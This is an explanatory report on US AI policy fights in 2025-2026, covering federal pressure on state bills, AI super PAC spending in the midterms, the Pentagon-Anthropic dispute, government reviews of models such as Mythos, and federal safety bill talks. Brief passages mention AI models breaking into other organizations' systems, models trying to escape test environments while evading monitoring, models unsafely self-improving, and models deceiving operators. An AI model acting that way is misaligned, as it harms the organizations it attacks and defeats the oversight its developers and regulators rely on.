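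In March 2026 Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, was promoting a bill that covered both large frontier models and companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Two weeks after praising the bill at a hearing, he supported an amendment that removed its rules on frontier models. MultiState attributes the change to White House intervention and reports that bills on frontier models in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed after federal pressure. It concludes that the White House was trying to block California-style safety requirements while letting states protect children from chatbots.

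Most state bills fail anyway, so federal pressure may not explain every one of these cases. Tennessee is the clearest example of its effect, because the sponsor dropped the part of his bill that the White House objected to and kept the rest. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) also found Republican legislators in several states who wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House. Their concerns about AI included its effects on children, jobs and privacy, so the pressure was not limited to bills on catastrophic risk. In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in broadband money.

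The threat of losing money could therefore influence legislators before Commerce had published any list. It worked best on Republicans, who had the most to lose from a quarrel with Trump. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) listed direct pressure on political allies as one of the administration's three main tactics, along with the order and its attempts to pass preemption in Congress. A private request to a Republican sponsor is also faster than a lawsuit and requires no legal theory.

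The earlier draft of the order fits this pattern, since it criticized SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. Frontier safety laws were probably a target of the administration's campaign, although the signed order and the court filings emphasized bias. If so, the order was more hostile to safety advocates than its text suggests. But the advocates' success may not have provoked it, because the White House could have opposed costly rules on leading AI companies regardless of who proposed them.

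Outside the states where the White House had the most influence, the campaign did not stop new legislation. In June, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, including what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators had retreated from broad laws on bias and were writing narrower ones. On December 1, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 53, published its review of the year. Jones (2026) described bipartisan interest in AI regulation in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

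## August 2025 to November 2026: AI money in the midterm elections

While the administration opposed state AI laws through agencies and courts, investors tried to influence who would write the next ones. In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, they launched the super PAC Leading the Future, which favors light regulation and a single national set of AI rules. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. The two groups' most expensive contest was for a House seat in Manhattan, and the winner agreed with much of what the losing candidate had said about AI.

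### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method, in which an industry raises a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who oppose the regulation it wants, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

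In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. It also helped defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was skeptical of cryptocurrency.

Attacks like these are partly meant to deter other politicians. Suppose fifty legislators are thinking about sponsoring a bill, and an industry has $10 million to stop them. Spending $200,000 against each would frighten few of them. If the industry instead spends everything against one legislator, who then loses, the other forty-nine have reason to fear they are next, provided they believe the money caused the defeat.

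Committees also donate to likely winners to earn goodwill from people who will probably be voting on bills with or without their money, and to advertise a high success rate.

### Leading the Future's donors and aims

Vlasto had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. His partner, Zac Moffatt, runs a conservative consulting firm and worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that they would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. In their press release, they promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain AI superiority, and the people who support them.

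The two leaders also said that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI and create a patchwork of regulation, and that their group would be the "counterforce". They were openly organizing against an opponent they did not identify. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the moratorium, and safety advocates had been only one part of the coalition that defeated it.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, said that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws and might not have existed without it. Kovacevich knows the industry well, but he is not neutral, because his group had opposed SB 53.

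Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million in 2025. Other supporters included the investor Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale and Perplexity.

The published figures for the group's funding mix announced amounts with money received. In August 2025 the founders said they had $100 million to start with. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the group planned to spend $125 million that year. Its main committee had received nearly $76 million by the end of June, Inc. (2026) reported. The network also has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. In 2025 the group and its nonprofit ran a $10 million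 campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws.

Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that this spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Alex Bores was an obvious first target because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a crowded Democratic primary whose winner was almost certain to take the seat. If he lost, legislators considering similar bills in other states would notice.

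### OpenAI keeps its distance

Many people saw Brockman's donation as OpenAI's. On June 1, 2026, OpenAI responded in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor knew about its operations. OpenAI also criticized astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one.

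Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputed how separate OpenAI and Leading the Future were. In May, Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, had written in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had been consulted when the super PAC was starting, but said he had no current role.

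Nobody has produced a record of a payment from OpenAI, so Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. OpenAI has a firmer link to the group through Lehane, who helped set it up. A few days after OpenAI criticized astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

OpenAI's employees had been complaining for weeks. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits their pressure with Brockman's change of course. The Brockmans were supposed to give a second $25 million early in 2026 but never did. In June Brockman told staff he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The public learned of this only at the end of September.

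Some employees funded the other side. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that supports AI regulation. It had raised about $742,000 by June 30, roughly a hundredth as much as Leading the Future's main committee. OpenAI employees also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and a third candidate.

By then Leading the Future's position on state laws had softened. Transformer reported in June that the group had endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars against the act's sponsor. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill that OpenAI supported, although another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The amendments that had weakened the RAISE Act may partly explain the change in Leading the Future's position. The change also suggests that the group's largest donors no longer agreed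 about frontier safety laws.

### Public First and Anthropic's donations

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the rival network. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the safety groups that fought the moratorium. Like Leading the Future, the network has a super PAC for each party. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), the network's priorities include more openness from AI companies, controls on chip exports, and opposition to federal preemption unless a strong national standard replaces the state laws.

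Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would back candidates, and named Marsha Blackburn, then running for governor of Tennessee, as one of the people the group supported. But in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate.

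The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group can pay for campaigns with other donors' money. Suppose a group has $20 million in unrestricted gifts and plans to spend half on education and half on campaigns. If a company then gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can spend all of the unrestricted money on campaigns without violating the restriction.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also donated $1 million of his own money, without that restriction, to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). So both Anthropic and OpenAI could say that no company money paid for campaign advertisements, though a leading executive at each had personally paid for some. Brockman gave 25 times as much as Amodei, but OpenAI itself gave nothing comparable to Anthropic's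 $40 million.

Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organizers told Axios that donors were reacting against the industry's attacks on candidates (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). If its figure is right, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the money by then, so the group was more than an arm of one company, though Anthropic was plainly one of its most important donors.

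### The New York primary

Bores and several other Democrats were running to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was leaving Congress, in New York's 12th District in central Manhattan. By February 19, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against Bores, and Public First's Democratic committee was starting to spend $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

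The advertisements mostly avoided AI policy. Early ones attacked Bores for his former job at Palantir and that company's work for immigration authorities, even though Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's supporters. Avoiding AI policy made tactical sense because Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that voters ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues. An argument about reporting deadlines for frontier developers would have swayed few of them. But someone who turned against Bores because of Palantir was not expressing a view of the RAISE Act.

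Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won on June 23 with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Reports of what the two sides spent differ by several million dollars:

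| Published | For Bores | Against Bores | Committees counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 (Bloomberg Government) | $450,000 | $1.1 million | The two networks |
| June 26 (Rogelberg) | $19 million | $8 million | Leading the Future and all pro-safety committees |
| October 29 (Sledge) | $21.3 million for both sides together | | The two networks |
| November 5 (Stan) | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | The two networks |

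The February figures are low because the campaign had barely begun. Rogelberg's $19 million is $4 million more than Stan's figure, and it includes pro-safety groups outside Public First, which would account for most of the difference. Sledge and Stan both counted the two networks, but their totals differ by nearly $2 million, possibly because they classified some allied committees differently.

By every count, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin after February. Rogelberg cites Transformer's totals for all races up to late June, which were nearly $28 million for the pro-safety groups and $22 million for their opponents. Outside Bores's New York race, however, the opponents spent more, about $14 million to the pro-safety groups' $9 million.

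Both sides had reason to be disappointed. Leading the Future had helped keep the candidate it had targeted out of Congress, but the seat went to another sponsor of the same law. Kovacevich thought Public First had wanted to boast that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, but it couldn't.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for safety laws and that OpenAI had subpoenaed, argued that the attack had backfired. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the reaction to its campaign had brought him within a few thousand votes of victory. A simpler explanation for much of the rise is that Bores's supporters spent $19 million, though they might have spent less if nobody had attacked him.

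It is equally hard to show that Leading the Future caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's $8 million together roughly matched the pro-safety spending for Bores. Vlasto did not claim credit, saying only that his group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

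### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, Stan reports, citing the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Sledge's figure of $50.7 million covers only what the two main networks spent on primaries, 42 percent of it on Bores's race. The $79 million includes spending by both sides, but it is well short of the $125 million that Leading the Future alone had planned to spend in 2026.

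After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers. Dayen (2026) similarly reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that industry donors were holding back because their money might hurt the candidates they wanted to help. A committee that wants allies in both parties also has a reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress, but the cryptocurrency industry still spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

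Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures around the country.

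### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Suppose it spends $100,000 supporting each of 18 candidates in safe seats, who all win, and $4 million supporting each of two candidates in close races, who both lose. It can advertise a 90 percent success rate, although it spent more than 80 percent of its money on candidates who lost.

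White's *Election results* avoids this problem by sorting races by how competitive they are before counting. A race is competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party. If they rate it likely or solid for a party, money for the favorite counts as backing a likely winner, and money for the other side counts as backing an underdog.

The method makes a large difference to Fairshake's record. The network's spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races where it supported a favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, about 56 percent. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Brown, whose 2024 defeat had greatly boosted Fairshake's reputation, won his race in Ohio.

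White reached the same general conclusion about the AI committees, which won safe races, while most of the money they spent in competitive races supported losing candidates. Her method corrects for easy victories, but counting winners can't measure everything the donors wanted. In New York, Bores's defeat would count as a success for Leading the Future, even though Lasher supported the same safety law. The count would also leave out any legislator who quietly dropped a bill for fear of becoming the next target, or who felt grateful for a donation he didn't need.

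### Reading the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". White wrote that the cryptocurrency and AI industries' statements barely indicated how badly the industries had done. Public First's claim is overstated. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better.

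The national swing to the Democrats explains this more easily. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, treats the results as a rejection of President Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had damaged. The Bench, a group that recruits Democratic candidates, reported in its memo *Election Night 2026* (2026) that its candidate in one South Carolina House district did 14.1 points better than the 2024 result, and its Senate candidate in Texas 25.5 points better. The group was advertising its own recruits, so these figures probably exceed the typical swing. Even so, Graham might well have lost even if no AI super PAC had spent money on the race.

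Data centers had their own effect on the elections. The ballot measures are the clearest evidence, because they involved no party labels or candidates, although campaigners chose where to hold them and may have picked favorable places. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. But in a Republican primary in Utah, Representative Blake Moore won without opposing a huge proposed data center, even though Karianne Lisonbee attacked him over it.

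People who vote against a data center may be worried about its water use, its size or their electricity bills. They may also fear that AI will escape human control, but the results don't show why they voted, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits where a company can build. A safety advocate who counted those 40 votes as support for frontier regulation would make the same mistake as an opponent who treated Colorado's law on bias as a safety law.

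The elections provide much less evidence about voters' views on AI safety itself. Both leading candidates in the New York primary supported it. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. His victory shows that a Republican could defy the industry and the White House and still win, at least in one district, but it doesn't show that voters chose him for that reason.

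In October 2026, a month before the general election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was probably right about the primaries, but he also had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI had spent months trying to distance itself from its president's donation. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

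## Washington in 2026: model reviews and a federal safety bill

In the first half of 2026, the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic out of government work, sought wider access to its newest model, and then took two of its later models off the market. Congress considered adopting federal safety rules in return for limits on state rules. By September, leading Senate Republicans were negotiating over a government power to block dangerous models, which was more than safety advocates had obtained from President Biden.

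### The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied the Defense Department under the $200 million agreement that Amodei had cited in October 2025 as a sign of good relations. Early in 2026, the department wanted the contract to permit "all lawful use" of the company's models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Around the beginning of March, the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage government systems. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* called this an effective blacklisting. Officials also began a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

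Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that officials had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing them. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The administration was still defending the label in May.

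The dispute began over contract terms, and neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned SB 53 or Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium. A military buyer can reasonably refuse to let a supplier decide which lawful operations its software may support, and a supplier can reasonably turn down the work. But the department could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Instead, it chose a penalty that also threatened Anthropic's sales to other defense contractors, which is hard to explain by the contract terms alone.

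Sacks's attacks the previous autumn may have made the company an easier target, though Lin's finding concerned its public stand in the contract dispute, not its support for state laws. The sides in the dispute also differed from those in the fight over safety bills. As the talks collapsed, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that he was trying to "save" his competitor, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

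### Mythos changes the White House's mind

Within two months, the White House was writing guidance to help agencies get around the Defense Department's label. Officials wanted Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. The company said Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws still unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos.

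Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale and gave about 50 companies access through Project Glasswing, so that firms whose software many others rely on could fix it before attackers had a similar tool. When Anthropic wanted to raise the number to about 120, the White House objected on security grounds. By then, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

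OpenAI's own tests and those of Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was almost as capable as Anthropic's, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The evidence of danger therefore did not come only from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in describing its model as uniquely powerful and which Sacks had already accused of fear-mongering.

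Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March and moved to a council of outside advisers on science and technology. He left before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model cannot have been the reason, but his departure may have made it easier for officials who wanted more oversight to act. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models through CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

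Officials disagreed about how far the reviews should go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, in which a company needs permission before selling a product. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Jack Clark of Anthropic had made almost the same objection to licenses in 2023. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the tests. CAISI had the experience, but its staff did not necessarily have access to classified information about the threats they were testing for.

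### The order Trump refused to sign

The draft order that came out of these arguments was much milder than Hassett's idea. It would have let developers choose whether to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for it. On May 21, executives were traveling to Washington for the signing ceremony when Trump called it off, saying he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

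Kahn attributes the cancellation to late lobbying by Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who each called Trump. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly told officials that he would not oppose the order. But he then warned Trump that voluntary tests would work like licenses and delay new models, and that a later administration could easily make the tests mandatory.

His second warning was reasonable, because the next president could start enforcing a voluntary procedure that was already in place. The first depends on how free companies would really have been to refuse. A developer that wanted federal contracts, and had seen what happened to Anthropic, might have felt it had to take part. Musk and Zuckerberg also had commercial reasons to object, since both were developing advanced models and a three-month wait may hurt a company more when it is trying to catch up with the leaders.

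In the same week, more than 60 other Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter urging him to go further than the draft by having the government test and approve powerful models before release. This requirement would have been close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. Humans First, a conservative group that wants technology to serve people instead of replacing them, organized the letter.

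In a poll of Republican voters released by the Future of Life Institute on May 22, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules. The second figure is weaker evidence of support than the first, because few people will tell a pollster that the government should permit a threat to national security. Even if both figures exaggerate support, most Republicans seemed to favor these rules, but three wealthy men with direct access to Trump had more influence over him that week.

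### The June order

Trump signed a weaker version of the order on June 2 without a ceremony, Newsday reported. The main change was that the government would receive models up to 30 days early instead of 90. The order requires officials to develop a classified method of measuring how well models can hack and to decide which models are capable enough for review. Hacking is only one of the dangers safety advocates had wanted the government to test for. The order also directs the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse through which companies can coordinate the repair of flaws that AI finds.

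The text states that the process is not a licensing or permission requirement. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's summary, quotes a White House post that denied the government was overseeing AI models and said that doing so would be "government overreach".

CSIS concluded that worries about Mythos had barely changed the administration's general approach. It noted that the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. This was a fair reading of the order, but the administration went far beyond the order over the next few weeks.

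### Models held back

Later in June, the government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively took them off the market, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a technology. A company that sells access over the internet cannot easily tell which users are foreigners, which may be why Anthropic suspended the models altogether. Anthropic then worked with officials on security, and Mythos returned on a limited basis after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that this work had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

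The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, and it came out on July 9. This request was milder than the directive Anthropic received. In May, officials had also restricted access to Mythos without paying the same attention to GPT-5.5. Resentment from the Defense Department dispute could explain the difference, as could a belief that Anthropic's models were more dangerous. Officials had published no criteria, so outsiders could not check either explanation.

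Sacks objected that Trump had promised to win the AI race by favoring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese models equal to the best American ones at cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, holding back an American model would do little to stop attackers, who could use a Chinese one, and would delay people who wanted to repair software with the American one. A delay can still help if the developer uses it to make the model harder to misuse, as Anthropic apparently did.

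Investors in the industry complained as much about uncertainty as about regulation. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear rules but found it hard to build a business around "a moving target". Before the June actions, critics quoted by Platformer had also warned that officials might block the release of models they considered "woke" or demand favors from companies. Ted Cruz had feared much the same from Biden's order. The risk is greatest when officials decide each case by undisclosed rules.

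In May, Trump had turned down voluntary testing after Sacks called it licensing in practice. In June his administration did something much closer to licensing, without a law or published standards. On August 4, officials went through a draft of the review framework they had written under the June order with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but they had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The risk that developers could train their models to pass the tests is a reason to keep the tests secret, but it does not justify concealing which models the government reviews or what happens when one fails.

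### A bargain over state laws

The White House was still pursuing preemption. In March it sent Congress the framework that Trump's December order had called for, a four-page document that Axios' *AI+ Government* described as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The framework would have Congress override state AI laws while keeping some safeguards (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action*, 2026). Democrats opposed it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged that only a bipartisan bill could pass (Mueller, *White House doubles down on AI bill*, 2026). Republicans were also divided over how AI affects children and voters (Axios, *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*, 2026).

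On June 4 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would impose binding federal duties on frontier developers, which safety advocates had sought since 2023. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

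The safety rules closely resembled SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft used the same revenue threshold for its main duties and defined catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures. Developers would have to publish their plans for managing such risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

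The draft was tougher than SB 53 in two respects. It required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), whereas California's legislators had removed audits from their bill. It also allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that broke the rules for 30 days could owe $30 million. Under SB 53, the same developer would owe at most $1 million if a court treated the whole period as one violation.

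The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws about its use or deployment. It would probably have left in place a law requiring employers to tell applicants about hiring software, but Trahan's office acknowledged that it would have overridden California's AB 2013, on training data. A requirement to test hiring software for bias before selling it could count as regulating either development or use, and some safety groups argued that the provision would override more state laws than it appeared to.

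Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The practical difference is that a state could still sue a developer that ignored the rules, even if the federal administration preferred not to. The state could not change the rules, however.

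### Who rejected the bargain

For safety advocates, the bill was a far better offer than the 2025 moratorium, which would have given them nothing in return. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation still called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress did little. Days before the draft appeared, his group began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

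If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a federal minimum. A federal maximum would force the state to accept 15 days until the preemption expired, even if models became so capable that two weeks was dangerously slow. Carson's argument is strongest when the technology changes faster than Congress can amend a law.

Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed it because he thought a national law should protect people at least as much as the state laws it displaces, citing child safety and consumer protection. That objection is weaker than Carson's, because many state laws on those subjects concern the use of AI, and the draft did not displace such laws. It may still have made political sense, because safety groups had defeated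 the moratorium with allies who cared about children, jobs and consumers, and those allies had very little to gain from audits of frontier developers. Anton Leicht had predicted that most of them would refuse such a deal.

House Democrats opposed the draft within hours of its release, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups opposed it too, but described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

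The argument for accepting the offer was that most states had no frontier safety law and Congress seldom makes such offers. Three years without new state rules on AI development might have been a fair exchange for mandatory audits. By refusing, safety advocates were betting that they could get similar requirements later without giving up state laws.

### Senate talks and the White House accord

The bet looked better after July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then confirmed three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. On July 20 Trump met Senate Republicans to discuss an AI package, but both chambers planned to be in session on only 33 of the year's remaining days, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026).

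By September, Ted Cruz was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, took these terms from a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have, so these terms may reflect what they hoped for more than what they had agreed on.

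The plan was still only a hope, but it was a large change for Cruz, who had attacked Biden's reporting rule and led the Senate fight for the moratorium. A power to block models goes well beyond anything in Biden's order or SB 53. Cruz had not changed his mind about state laws and still wanted a federal standard to deal with what he called a "burgeoning patchwork".

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and had made her concerns public. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups sent Senate leaders a letter demanding binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules.

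The letter called advanced AI a substantial catastrophic risk and "plausibly" an existential one. Its signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which works mainly on AI catastrophes. Opponents of the moratorium had hardly mentioned such risks a year earlier. The letter cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for urgency, but safety advocates' way of describing the danger had clearly spread to their allies.

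On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. Companies that train frontier models agreed that they should monitor their models' abilities, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

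On paper, the accord is stricter than SB 53 in one way, because it requires an outside auditor and California does not. But if an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed half of its models' attempts to break out of a test environment, the auditor would report this to the board, and the company could keep it from the government and the public. If the board decided that fixing the problem would take too long, nobody could fine the company.

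Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei and Sacks understood the accord differently. Amodei, who had signed it, called it only "a start", while Sacks, who had not, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump. Both could find support in the accord, which mentions that its measures might eventually become law.

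### Proposals that keep state laws

Cantwell published her own principles on October 7. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, government experts and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would have to report serious failures, including a model unsafely improving itself or other models without human instruction. An aide told Roll Call that national security officials might be best at testing whether models can help with weapons, and outside groups at testing whether models deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell left the penalties for later negotiation.

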